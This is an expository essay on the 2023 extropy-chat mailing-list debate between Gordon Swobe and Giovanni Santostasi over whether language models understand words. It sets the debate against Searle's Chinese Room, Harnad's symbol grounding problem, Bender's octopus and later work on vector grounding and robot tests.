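# Giovanni Santostasi and Gordon Swobe on whether language models understand language

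## The 2023 mailing-list debate and the ideas behind it

In March and April 2023, Gordon Swobe and Giovanni Santostasi argued on extropy-chat, a public mailing list, about whether large language models understand words. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI had released the newest one, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Swobe held that such a model has only the forms of words, the marks or sounds themselves, and no access to their referents, the things the words stand for. Santostasi held that meaning lies in relations between things, and that text carries those relations. Two older arguments from the philosophy of mind underlie Swobe's position, John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) and Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990).

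### The list and the two men

Extropy-chat is a mailing list of the transhumanist movement, whose members hope that technology will lengthen human life and expand human abilities. Max More and Tom Bell founded the list's parent body, the Extropy Institute, in 1990, and its board voted to close it in 2006, according to its president, Natasha Vita-More (*Extropy Institute's Future*, 2006). The list continued after the institute closed. Its archive begins about a year and a half after the older Extropians list's archive ends, according to a reader's comment under *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*.

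Santostasi trained as an astrophysicist and worked on gravitational waves at Louisiana State University. *Detectability of Gravitational Waves from SN 1987A*, by Santostasi, Johnson and Frank, calculates whether a planned detector could pick up waves from a spinning neutron star that the supernova may have left behind. Santostasi then moved into sleep research. Northwestern University's *Using Sound to Improve Deep Sleep, Memory* (2014) credits him with the algorithm that reads a sleeper's brain activity and times bursts of soft noise to the slow waves of deep sleep. *Acoustic Enhancement of Sleep Slow Oscillations and Concomitant Memory Improvement*, by Papalambros, Santostasi and colleagues (2017), tested the method on thirteen people aged 60 to 84, whose overnight recall of word pairs improved more with the sounds than on a silent control night. Bitcoin Asia's speaker biography, *Giovanni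 Santostasi, Ph.D.*, also lists neural networks and the study of consciousness among his fields, though he is now best known for a mathematical model of Bitcoin's growth.

Little is publicly known about Swobe beyond his posts. They go back at least to December 2009, when he was already defending Searle on the same list.

### How an LLM of early 2023 learned from text

Training starts with an enormous collection of writing, which software cuts into tokens (words or fragments of words). The network takes in one stretch of tokens at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make that token more probable. It repeats this over the whole collection. Nobody writes in a grammar,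 a set of facts or any rules of deduction. Fleuret (2023), in *Strange Minds*, describes the result as a simple program that becomes complex through training. To produce text, the finished model predicts one token, adds it to the text so far and predicts again. Developers of chat models added a second round of training, in which people wrote and rated sample answers to shape how the model replies.

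During training on text, a network is exposed to the word "pear" alongside other words, but never to an actual pear. Both sides on the list accepted this description but disagreed about what a network might develop internally to predict well.

GPT-4 made the question more pressing because it could do more than many people had thought a model could learn from text. *Has the symbol grounding problem just gone away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how its writer had always expected machines to connect words with the world as a by-product of general progress, but to learn this more as a child does, starting with physical objects. The idea that a model might get so far on text alone would have sounded to him like a parody of his own view.

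Jason Resch, a regular contributor, made most of the software developer's case for GPT-4 on the list. In *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, Resch (2023) pointed out that models trained only to predict text could answer questions, translate, summarise and write programs. He also cited an experiment in which an early version of GPT-4, not yet trained on images, read a description of how some rooms connected and drew their layout. In the same exchange, Swobe called the performance "absolutely amazing" and granted that LLMs construct internal models of reality. But he was unwilling to call those models mental, and asked how an LLM could know anything, any more than his pocket calculator knows the rules of mathematics.

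A sceptic who concedes both the behaviour and the internal models will not be persuaded by any further feat from GPT-4, so his case has to rest on an argument of principle, such as the one Searle published in 1980.

### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle imagines a man who knows English but no Chinese, alone in a room. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. A rulebook in English tells him which Chinese characters to pass back, and he follows it by matching shapes. His answers are so good that the people outside think a fluent speaker wrote them, yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. The man does what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concludes that no digital computer understands Chinese merely by running the right program, because "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese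 Room Argument*).

Searle later gave the argument a bare logical form, which Swobe (2009), in *The symbol grounding problem in strong AI*, set out for the list. In slightly plainer words it runs:

1. Programs are formal: they operate on symbols by their form (syntax).
2. Minds have mental contents: their thoughts mean something (semantics).
3. Form neither makes up meaning nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs neither make up minds nor suffice for them.

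The argument depends mainly on the third premise. The Chinese room is meant to support it, since the man inside handles the symbols correctly by their form without understanding what they mean.

Other members of the list had complained that Searle assumes what he sets out to prove. Swobe replied that the first premise is only that programs perform formal operations, which doesn't rule out that they do other things or have meanings. To illustrate this, he added a joke premise that Zeus loved the Extropians so much that he gave programs semantics. With that addition, all three of Searle's premises could be true and programs could still have minds. Swobe concluded that anyone who accepts the premises but thinks programs can have minds must replace Zeus with a serious explanation of how programs get semantics.

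He was right that the argument is not circular. But his challenge applies only to people who accept premise 3. Someone who thinks that enough form, with the right structure, does give meaning can reject that premise and has no need for a Zeus. Santostasi's 2023 claim that relations are enough for meaning amounts to such a rejection.

The best-known objection to the Chinese room argument, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook and paper might, just as a person can understand a language though no single neuron does. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rulebook and did every step in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

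Searle gave the same kind of answer to a related objection, which supposes that the program simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. In the passage that Swobe copied to the list on 20 December 2009, Searle imagines the man turning valves in a vast set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until the Chinese answers come out. He says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that if anyone suspects the two together do, the man can in principle run the pipes in his imagination. Searle concludes that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's causal power to produce mental states. The example has some bearing on LLMs, because it shows that Searle did not exempt a program from his argument merely because it was organised like a network of neurons. He also thought that adding cameras and microphones would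 not help, because they would supply "just more Chinese", a phrase that *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) repeats.

Memorising the rulebook defeats the systems reply only if a man must be aware of any understanding that goes on inside his head. A defender of the reply can deny this, because the man's execution of the rules may produce a second process with states that he does not share. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) makes a version of this point, arguing that if a simulation reproduced a person's exact state, one could suppose that it understood the symbols and that the person's experience grounded them. Searle finds the idea absurd, but his intuition concerns a feat that no one could perform, so it gives only weak support to a universal claim about programs. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* concludes more modestly that, since the part that manipulates the symbols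 does not understand them, anyone who says that the whole system does must explain how.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad asked whether someone with no language at all could learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. She looks up a character and finds a row of other characters, and however long she continues, each lookup leads only to more characters. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) stresses that Chinese must be her first language. This condition matters because a person who already spoke English could treat the dictionary as a code and try to match its patterns to things she knows, while a first-time learner has nothing to match them to.

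A Chinese reader can understand the same dictionary, but only because she already knows what its symbols mean. Harnad's symbol grounding problem is how the meaning of symbols could belong to the system that uses them instead of being, in words that *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads." His answer was to connect a set of elementary symbols directly to the world. These symbols name categories of objects and events that the system can recognise through its senses, and all other symbols are built by combining them. For example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

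*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), from Harnad's research group, treats the size of the base as a graph problem. Each word in a dictionary is a point, with an arrow to it from each word in its definition. Where words define one another, the arrows form a circle, and a learner who knows none of the words in the circle can't learn any of them from definitions alone. The base must therefore include at least one word from every circle. In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, his published conversation with the chatbot, Harnad calls the smallest such set a "MinSet". A learner who has acquired those words through the senses can learn all the rest by reading.

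Harnad argues that most of a vocabulary can come from words alone, as long as some of it has another source. An LLM trained purely on text has no other source, so his account implies that none of its vocabulary is grounded.

Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish Harnad's problem from Searle's argument in two ways, though people often treat them as the same. First, Searle concluded that no program could ever understand just by being a program, whereas Harnad thought his problem could be solved and proposed a solution. Second, Searle's argument was aimed at neural networks as well as older AI systems that applied explicit rules to symbols, while Harnad's 1990 argument was aimed only at the rule-based systems. Neural networks were part of Harnad's solution. They would sort sensory input into categories, which would connect the elementary symbols to things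 in the world.

Harnad's original paper therefore doesn't settle the question for GPT-4 by itself. GPT-4 is a neural network, but it learned from text, whereas Harnad wanted his networks to learn from the senses. His question about symbols can still be asked of GPT-4 in another form. Mollo and Millière's title refers to vectors, the lists of numbers with which such networks represent words, and one can ask what connects those numbers to the world. But this restated problem needs its own defence, because a body of text differs from a dictionary in ways that might matter. The training text uses a word like "cat" in countless sentences, with all their regularities, rather than defining it once.

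### From Swobe's posts of 2009 to the threads of 2023

Swobe had brought Searle's and Harnad's ideas together long before LLMs existed. In December 2009 he defended the Chinese Room in a thread named after Harnad's problem, "The symbol grounding problem in strong AI". His chief opponent there, Stathis Papaioannou, thought it was an open question whether systems with only syntax could have meanings. In a passage that Papaioannou (2009) quotes and answers, Swobe calls the computational theory of mind "incredible" and doubts that a mind running only on programs could have everything that biological minds have. The thread was still active on 6 January 2010, when Papaioannou challenged him with Searle's own discussion of a brain that surgeons gradually replace with silicon.

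The linguist Emily Bender had compared an LLM to a person looking at Cherokee writing without knowing Cherokee. On 25 March 2023, Resch named the Chinese Room and objected that Bender was repeating Searle's mistake. He said she looked at the computer only at its lowest level, where everything is symbol manipulation, just as everything in a brain is neurons or atoms at its lowest level. His objection is a version of the systems reply to Searle. Swobe agreed that Bender's argument was "similar to Searle's" and stood by it. He then brought in symbol grounding, saying that LLMs lack grounding in "the world of conscious experience". Harnad's solution to the grounding problem had been a capacity to pick things out through the senses, which a robot might have. Swobe's condition is stricter, and no test of what a machine can pick out would show that the machine had met it.

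The main threads, with the dates by which they were running, were these:

- **18 March**, "LLM's cannot be concious" (the spelling is original). Adrian Tymes (2023) argues that consciousness needs volition and initiative, which a pure LLM lacks. By 23 March he and Resch are debating whether an intelligence could learn meaning from a dictionary or from Wikipedia, and Tymes allows that it could if the data included suitable referents, since referents are data too.
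- **23 March**, "Bender's Octopus". Swobe (2023) introduces Bender's story of an octopus that learns to imitate English from telegraph signals, to show that LLMs "lack referents."
- **30 March**, "GPT-4 on its inability to solve the symbol grounding problem". Swobe (2023) opens with GPT-4's own account of its limits. Two weeks later Santostasi (2023) is arguing in the same thread that language can have meaning without referents.
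- **2 April**, "Language models are like mirrors". Resch (2023) answers Swobe's quotations from GPT-4 with a different chatbot's claim to understand.
- **30 April**, "ChatGPT the Professor of Understanding". Swobe (2023) questions ChatGPT in the role of a professor.

Besides Swobe and Santostasi, the main participants were Resch, Tymes, Brent Allsop and Stuart LaForge.

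## Swobe's argument that words need referents

Swobe gave his fullest statement of the argument on 13 April 2023, in answer to Santostasi. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. A word gets its meaning from its referent.
2. A speaker and a listener understand each other because both have access to the referent.
3. An LLM learns only from the forms of words, so it has no access to referents.
4. Therefore an LLM grasps no meanings.

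Swobe wrote that words are "empty, meaningless symbols" to the model. He allowed that a speaker and a listener may have slightly different referents for a word, as long as the basic meaning gets across. Unlike Searle's Chinese Room, which was an argument about programs as such, Swobe's argument is about what a model learned from, so it seems to leave room for a machine with some other source of information to understand words.

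Swobe expected "amazing feats" from GPT-4 and thought that language models would eventually surpass people in intelligence, or in what he preferred to call "apparent intelligence". He doubted only that they would know what they were saying. His argument doesn't depend on how well they perform, so GPT-4's successes and failures aren't evidence for or against it. His favourite illustration ends in a failure, so it fits this argument awkwardly.

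### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the octopus thought experiment in 2020, and Swobe posted a magazine's retelling of it on 23 March 2023. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. It starts answering in B's place, and A doesn't notice. Then A reports that an angry bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus fails to help because, in the version Swobe copied, it has "no idea what bears or sticks are."

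The story's prediction is that a system that has learned only from messages will fail when someone needs practical help with real objects. Its claim about meaning is that even the system's successful messages mean nothing to the system.

The prediction has not held up well. Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that LLMs often give plausible answers to such questions, including how to build a coconut catapult, and that a superintelligent octopus should do even better. One could reply that the octopus had overheard only two people, while an LLM was trained on a great deal of advice about bears. But that reply attributes the octopus's failure to having too little text rather than to never having met a bear.

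Swobe didn't defend the prediction. He wrote that Bender's point was that LLMs don't know the meaning of any word, not that ChatGPT couldn't produce sensible sentences about sticks and bears. Mollo and Millière's retelling suits this reading, because their castaways might never notice the switch. Their version is fairer to LLMs but less persuasive. In the original, the octopus's ignorance shows when the bear attacks. Without that scene, readers have only their intuition that the signals mean nothing to the octopus, and Swobe's opponents didn't share that intuition.

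Bender and Koller also defined meaning differently from Swobe, as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate. For them, the octopus's lack of any such intention therefore matters as much as the fact that it has never seen a stick.

### First contact, by pointing and by radio

Swobe's second illustration built on a remark by Adrian Tymes that an LLM's situation resembles first contact in science fiction. In it, Kirk and Spock of *Star Trek* beam down to a planet and meet an alien. Kirk points to a rock and says "rock", and the alien points to it and says "fwerasa". After a few such exchanges, they can begin to translate. Swobe concluded that if the crew never landed and could only exchange digital radio signals with the planet, no communication would be possible and the signals would be "all noise".

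Swobe was right about the power of pointing. Santostasi replied with a chatbot's description of the Talking Heads experiment, in which Luc Steels and colleagues gave robotic agents cameras and let them work out a shared vocabulary. The chatbot presented this as a language without direct physical referents, but in its own description the agents pointed at objects in front of them and named what they saw, much as Kirk and the alien do.

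The radio case is less favourable to him. In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, his language for radio contact with beings who share no language with us. It begins with numbers, which need no code because a run of three pulses is itself an instance of three. The sender transmits many examples of a run of pulses followed by an unfamiliar signal and a shorter run, until the receiver can work out that the signal means "greater than". Lincos introduces signs for equality and addition in the same way. Later lessons teach units of time with signals that last exactly that long. The thread in which Swobe defended the octopus contains a simpler scenario of this kind, in which two parties trade strings such as "111000" and "111111000000" to show that they both understand progression.

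Radio messages can also carry pictures. Centauri Dreams' *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021) points out that compressed images in an interstellar message would look like random noise to a naive receiver, but occasional uncompressed ones would stand out.

So a signal can contain samples of some of the things it is about, such as numbers, order and duration. It can't contain samples of physical objects such as rocks, so Lincos has to build up to them through description. Lincos also assumes a receiver who can already count. It refutes the claim "It's all noise", but doesn't show that a system could start with no prior knowledge.

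Ordinary text also contains samples of things that English has words for. An LLM's training data is full of commas, questions, repetitions, rhymes and lists of four items. Swobe's third premise is therefore too strong as he stated it, since the text itself contains the referents of a few words. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad puts the MinSet, the base vocabulary that has to come through the senses, at as few as 1,000 words, drawn from those that children learn earliest. Text will not contain the referents of many of those words, so these samples may not help an LLM much.

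### What Swobe counted as a referent

On 13 April Swobe defined his central term, "referent," as what you mean when you say a word. He wrote that it may be an object you perceive or imagine, or an abstract idea, and summed it up as "whatever the word stands for."

This conflates things that the logician Gottlob Frege separated in his 1892 essay on sense and reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference, the planet Venus, but different senses, because each presents the planet in a different way. That is why people had to discover that they are the same body. A phrase can also have a sense without any reference, as "the largest number" does. Frege distinguished both from the idea, the private image that a word calls up in one person's mind. He compared the three to looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon is the reference, the image inside the telescope,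 which any observer can share, is the sense, and the image on one observer's retina is the idea.

On one reading, Swobe's referents are references in Frege's sense, so the referent of "pear" is the fruit. The third premise then looks reasonable, since a model's training data contains no actual pears. But the first premise fails, because "dragon", one of Santostasi's examples, has a meaning even though there are no dragons, and the two names for Venus differ in meaning even though they share a referent.

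Swobe's own definition avoids that trouble because it lets an imagined dragon or an abstract idea be the referent. But the third premise then no longer follows from the facts about training. A model trained only on text has never encountered a pear, but it may still have formed ideas. Swobe therefore needs a further premise, that a network trained on text has no ideas, which was the point in dispute. He had already granted that LLMs build internal models of reality and had objected only to calling those models mental.

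He objected because, as he wrote in a message that Resch answered on 26 March, understanding "involves the capacity to consciously hold something in mind." With that premise, the argument is that an LLM isn't conscious, so its internal models are not ideas, and so its words have no referents for it. The conclusion now depends on the claim about consciousness and no longer on the fact that the model learned from text. Someone who thinks that GPT-4 might be conscious has no reason to accept the first step. The point about referents is also unnecessary, because if GPT-4 isn't conscious, Swobe's conclusion follows directly from his premise about understanding.

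Resch made a related point about the word "wisdom". He said that nobody ever points to a thing and calls it wisdom, and that people work out what the word means from hundreds of examples of its use. If the referent of "wisdom" is an abstract idea, people learn that idea largely through language. Swobe could answer that they bring a lifetime of experience to those examples. That would be a better argument than the one from his definition, and it is close to Harnad's view that some words must get their meaning through the senses. But it also implies that giving a machine senses might help it understand language.

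### Photographs, cameras and robots

Swobe expected someone to propose adding photographs to the training data, but he wrote that the machine would receive only ones and zeros. In his view, it could detect a colour by its wavelength without seeing the colour, and it could likewise detect shapes without seeing them.

Searle had answered the "robot reply" to the Chinese Room in the same way. In that reply, the computer is inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. Searle puts the man from the room in the computer's place. The man doesn't know that some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and that some of those he passes out drive the robot's motors, so to him they are only more symbols.

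The trouble with both answers is that a brain doesn't receive colours either. The retina turns light into nerve impulses, which have no colour. When Swobe complained that LLMs have no Rosetta Stone, Resch replied that children have none either, since what a child sees when it hears a word is "ultimately just a statistical co-occurrence of ungrounded sensory inputs." He had also described how the early layers of an image-recognition network detect edges, and later layers detect shapes and then whole objects. The visual cortex works in a similar way, and cells in its first stage respond to edges. If a code of ones and zeros rules out contact with the world, a code of nerve impulses should too. Swobe could reply that the brain's processing ends in conscious sight and the machine's does not, but that again relies on the premise about consciousness.

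Harnad agrees with Swobe about ChatGPT but thinks Searle's argument fails against a robot. His *Language writ large* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. A machine passes T2 if it is indistinguishable from a person in conversation, and T3 if it is also indistinguishable in what it can do with the things it talks about. Searle could run a T2 program himself, because a computation is the same whatever carries it out, and he could report that he understood nothing. He couldn't become the T3 robot by running its program, because sensing and moving are physical processes, and a man who handles the symbols from a camera is not doing what the camera does.

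By late 2026, machines could do some of what T3 asks for. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, including all ten in which the robot had to add a given number to the one already on an abacus. In the laundry task, no model had any laundry in the washing machine at the end of an episode. Anthropic had found in July that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, and did much better when they supervised an already trained controller.

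These results fall far short of T3, and the robot was a simulation. But a model that carries the right box to the right shelf on request has some referential competence, the skill of connecting words with things. Swobe's third premise, that the model has access only to word forms, is no longer true of such systems. His only remaining objection to them is the reply about ones and zeros.

### "Four", "4" and "IV"

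Swobe and Resch also argued about mathematics, a subject where the senses matter least. Resch thought GPT-4's drawing of the connected rooms showed that the model had linked English words to "objective mathematical structures", such as graphs (networks of points and lines), and was no longer just replacing symbols with more symbols.

On 14 April Swobe replied that mathematical symbols need referents just as words do. "Four", "4" and "IV" differ in form but mean the same thing because they refer to the same number. He argued that a system that translates English into mathematics has exchanged one set of symbols for another, which doesn't show that it has grounded either. Resch had said that GPT-4 had "overcome" the grounding problem rather than solved it. Swobe agreed that it had overcome the problem, for both mathematics and English, but said it had done so through powerful statistical analysis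 of patterns, without understanding any meanings.

Swobe was right that translation alone proves little. A phrasebook can match "four" with "vier" without understanding either word. But a graph of four connected rooms has four points, joined as the rooms are. Unlike a translation, it is an example of the structure, like the pulses in Lincos, and not just a name for it.

Swobe also had to explain how people reach the referents of mathematics, since nobody can see or touch the number four. He favoured platonism, the view that numbers exist independently of us, and held that we can "see" mathematical truths in our minds. He added that perhaps Kant was closer to right in treating quantity as a category built into human understanding. He thought it clear that people reach these referents, however they do it. With pears, he could say that the machine lacks eyes and hands, but these give people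 no access to the number four either, so he has no account of what the machine is missing in mathematics.

Swobe's position is even harder to defend if numbers are only positions in a structure, as many philosophers of mathematics hold. Paul Benacerraf made the classic case for this view in 1965. Mathematicians can build the numbers out of sets in more than one way. In Ernst Zermelo's version the number 1 is not a member of the number 3, and in John von Neumann's it is. Arithmetic is the same in both, so it gives us no reason to pick either version's set as the real 3. All that matters about 3 is how it relates to the other numbers, for example that it comes after 2 and before 4.

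If that is right, a learner who grasps those relations knows all there is to know about the referent of "3". Text can convey those relations completely, which it can't do for the taste of a pear. "Four", "4" and "IV" would then have in common their position in three systems of notation, and a network could in principle work this out from how people use them. Swobe's argument doesn't address whether a given model has done so or has only memorised many sums, which depends on the model's internal workings. Mollo and Millière grant something similar for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. They consider these a small and special class, because such words don't stand for things in the world. Understanding number words would not by itself give a model an understanding of words like "pear".

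### Whether a model can borrow its referents

LLMs learn from text written by people who had seen pears, so a model might inherit its referents from those writers. Swobe did not consider this possibility, which has been central to the later debate.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, come closest to his conclusion. They argue that LLMs don't solve the symbol grounding problem but circumvent it, by exploiting text whose writers had already connected their words to the world. This is nearly what Swobe meant when he accepted "overcome". They set out the difference between people and models in the notation of category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the arrows between them. A person's route to beliefs about the world runs through reading and interpreting texts, but there is also an arrow for direct experience, from the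 person to the world. The model's route runs from a prompt to an output, which a human user must then interpret, and it has no arrow for experience. An answer counts as sound if

P_AI ⊆ P_human,

that is, if everything it tells the user is something that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable sources. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers.

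The notation makes the position clear but doesn't prove it. The model has no arrow for experience because Floridi and colleagues chose not to draw one, and they likewise chose to leave the interpretation of its output to the user. They extend their conclusion to cameras and robots because these still process digital representations. Swobe makes the same reply about photographs, and the same objection about nerve impulses applies. Floridi and colleagues concede that whether a much richer coupling of senses and movement could ground a system's words remains contentious.

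Harnad thinks "circumvent" is too kind a word and calls it cheating with a superhuman store of crib notes from people whose own words are grounded. He also objects that an arrow for experience does not fully capture grounding, which requires the ability to act on things as well as receive input from them. He disagrees with Swobe too, arguing that the experience grounding requires need not be felt and that why any of it is felt is a separate problem. If so, Swobe was wrong to make consciousness a condition of having referents, though he could still be right that GPT-4 had none.

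Mollo and Millière make the strongest case on the other side. They argue that an internal state refers to something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping it helped earlier animals survive, and learning can similarly give a function to a state inside a network. LLMs meet the first condition through human testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because their use of the word goes back through other speakers to people who have.

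The second condition is harder to meet, since predicting the next token is a task about text. Mollo and Millière appeal to the later round of training, in which people rate a model's answers. When the raters prefer true answers to false ones, training strengthens the internal states that help the model get the facts right, which gives those states the function of tracking the world. More tentatively, they think prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered one square of that representation, its predicted moves changed to fit.

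On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Connecting a finished language model to a robot adds nothing unless success and failure in the world then change the model's internal states. They accept the strange consequence that a network with exactly the same weights, acquired by pure chance, would refer to nothing, although it would give the same answers.

Floridi and colleagues reply that any tracking inside a model is parasitic on the human grounding of its training text. Mollo and Millière had already answered that this explains how the model's states came to refer and doesn't show that they fail to, since most people's talk of uranium depends on others in the same way. But the comparison with uranium is weaker than it looks, because someone who has never seen uranium has seen metals and felt weight and heat, and can use those words to understand the new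 one. A model trained only on text would have to get every word secondhand. Harnad makes this objection in his post *Vector Grounding?*, where he writes that grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down."

The chain that Mollo and Millière describe ends in direct contact with the world, but other people made that contact. They hold that this is enough, while Harnad requires each learner to have made some of the contact itself. If Mollo and Millière are right, Swobe's third premise is false even for a model trained only on text. His conclusion might still be true, because they don't claim that such a model understands anything.

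## Santostasi's argument that relations give words their meaning

Santostasi made his case in two messages on 13 April 2023, with a reply from Swobe between them. In the first, he argued against the idea that a word gets its meaning by pointing to an object. He wrote that there are 7,500 cultivars of apple, in many colours, sizes and shapes, so it is unclear which of them the word would point to. When he searched Google for "apple", he got the computer company and had to add "fruit" to find the fruit. He said the word "fruit" is also unclear, since some people exclude tomatoes and he doesn't, and that "love", "thinking" and "dragon" have no referents in physical reality.

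Swobe answered that this was mostly the problem of universals, a philosophical debate dating back to Plato about how one word or property can apply to many separate things. He thought it did not address the fact that a speaker means something by a word and a listener understands it.

Santostasi then went further and claimed that an apple is itself made of relations. People recognise one by its size and weight compared with other things, its roundness, its symmetry and the indent at the top. So even when a word refers to a thing, that thing consists of relations. "The meaning is the connections," he concluded. This is the relational view of meaning, which holds that a word's meaning is its place in a web of relations to other words and concepts.

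The examples in the first message show that a word can refer to more than one thing, but not that language could do without reference. A word that applies to 7,500 cultivars still applies to apples and not to chairs. The search for "apple" shows that readers need context to choose between two meanings, but those meanings are distinct because one concerns a fruit and the other a company. Stuart LaForge had made a similar point in March about "terrific", which once described horrifying things and now describes wonderful ones. By LaForge's own account, the word's referent had changed.

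"Dragon" is a better example, but people learn it from words like "lizard", "wings" and "fire", much as Harnad's learner gets "zebra" from horses and stripes. One word can have meaning without a referent if other words have referents, but that doesn't show that all words could lack referents at once, as Santostasi needed to show. Later that day he wrote that one could talk about apples and pears by comparing their shapes, even if both were made-up objects in a fictional world. But readers can understand a novelist's description of two invented fruits because they already know what "round" means.

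Santostasi's claim that an apple is a bundle of relations has a different weakness. Even if it is true, those relations are between things, such as being heavier than a plum, and people learn many of them by holding the fruit and looking at it. A text contains relations between words, some of which match the relations between things. Santostasi's case depends on how much a learner can work out about things from those matches.

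### Conversations without objects

Three weeks earlier, on 24 March, Santostasi had asked GPT-4 for a study of a language built without physical referents. GPT-4's answer was Luc Steels's Talking Heads experiment, but even its description of the experiment supported Swobe's position better than Santostasi's.

Steels's publications confirm this. *The origins of syntax in visually grounded robotic agents* (Steels 1998), which GPT-4 cited, describes two robotic heads, each with a black-and-white camera that could turn and tilt. One scene contained a horse, a house and a wooden puppet. Software divided the image into segments and measured the area, brightness and position of each. The speaking robot chose a segment, found features that set it apart from the others and sent words for them. The exchange succeeded only if the meaning the hearer decoded fitted what it saw. Steels presented the work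 as an answer to "the lack of grounding" in AI systems of the time. In *The Talking Heads experiment* (2015), he calls the exchanges "games of reference" and says that meaning starts out tied to the environment and the body. He also says that a program can do well in the Turing test only by cheating, by which he means manipulating symbols with no notion of what they mean.

The experiment favours Santostasi in one respect. The robots' first concepts were contrasts, such as the lighter and darker halves of the brightness scale, and a word was useful because it separated one segment from its neighbours. The words' meanings were therefore relational, but the relations were between measurements of things the robots could see.

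Santostasi later asked GPT-4 how two beings from different dimensions, with no shared laws of physics, might begin to communicate. GPT-4 wrote both parts. In the exchange Santostasi posted, being A sends "1010101010" and B answers "1100110011". A sends "100100100100" and B answers "111000111000". Then A sends strings of 2, 4 and 6 digits, and B answers with strings of 3, 6 and 12 digits. GPT-4 concluded that B had shown it understood progression.

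At most, the two beings have agreed about patterns, which a signal can contain in full. Neither has said anything about its own dimension. Even the agreement is doubtful, since A's strings grow by two digits each time while B's double in length, and a real correspondent might have taken that difference for a misunderstanding. Because one author wrote both parts, no misunderstanding could appear in the exchange.

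### GPT-4's pear

Santostasi's third piece of evidence was a drawing. He thought that code was a good way to find out whether GPT-4 understood anything "beyond words and language", so he had it draw fruit in SVG, a format that describes pictures by coordinates. Its apple was a red circle 80 units across. Its pear was a light green shape with this outline:

M 50 30 Q 70 60, 50 100 Q 30 60, 50 30

The outline starts at the point (50, 30), curves down to (50, 100) and curves back up on the other side. The second coordinate, y, counts downwards from the top of the picture. The points (70, 60) and (30, 60) pull the two curves outwards without lying on them. If *t* runs from 0 at the top of the pear to 1 at the bottom, the height and width at each stage are

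y = 30 + 60*t* + 10*t*²  and  width = 80*t*(1 − *t*).

The pear is widest at *t* = ½, where each side is 10 units from the centre line. It is therefore 20 units wide and 70 tall, and its stem is half as wide as the fruit. It comes to a point at both ends, and its widest part is at y = 62.5, slightly above the middle. It is about 10.9 units wide ten units below the top and about 8.9 units wide ten units above the bottom. GPT-4 described it as having "a narrower top and a wider bottom", which fits real pears but is the opposite of what it drew.

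The result looks more like a leaf than a pear, but GPT-4 had connected "apple" with a round red shape and "pear" with a longer green one, and had given both fruits a stem. Swobe's objection to such feats, which he made to Resch the next day about mathematics, was that turning one set of symbols into another grounds neither. But a browser turns this code into a shape with real proportions, which anyone can compare with a pear. GPT-4 could describe a pear correctly and still fail to draw one. The failure may be weak evidence about its idea of a pear, since it had to place the curves by arithmetic without seeing the result. Changing both 60s to 95 would have put the widest part at y = 80 and nearly rounded off the bottom. Its success may be equally weak evidence, because it could have learned from other people's code for drawing fruit.

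Studies of models' internal states give better evidence. Søgaard (2025) draws on several in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that text-trained models arrange their vectors for colour words partly as people arrange the colours by similarity. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from a model's internal states. The likeness is between the pattern of distances among the vectors and the pattern among the colours, not between the vector for "red" and red itself. Søgaard's explanation is that a model is too small to memorise its training text, so it has to predict, and it predicts better if its internal states are organised like the things the text describes. This is good evidence for Santostasi's claim that text carries relations that hold outside it, at least for colour and place, though not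 for the outlines of fruit.

### Maps, blueprints and redness

Santostasi was also arguing with Brent Allsop, who held that text alone can never tell anyone what redness is like. Santostasi agreed, but didn't consider it an objection. He compared Allsop to someone who touches the blue line on a map and complains that it isn't wet. A map is useful because it leaves out the water and keeps what a traveller needs. Likewise, nobody faults a car's blueprint because its engine doesn't move, and anyone who wants to drive can build the car. He thought a scientific description of seeing red should explain the process, and needn't make the reader see red. He allowed that redness might be a computation whose result one can only get by running it.

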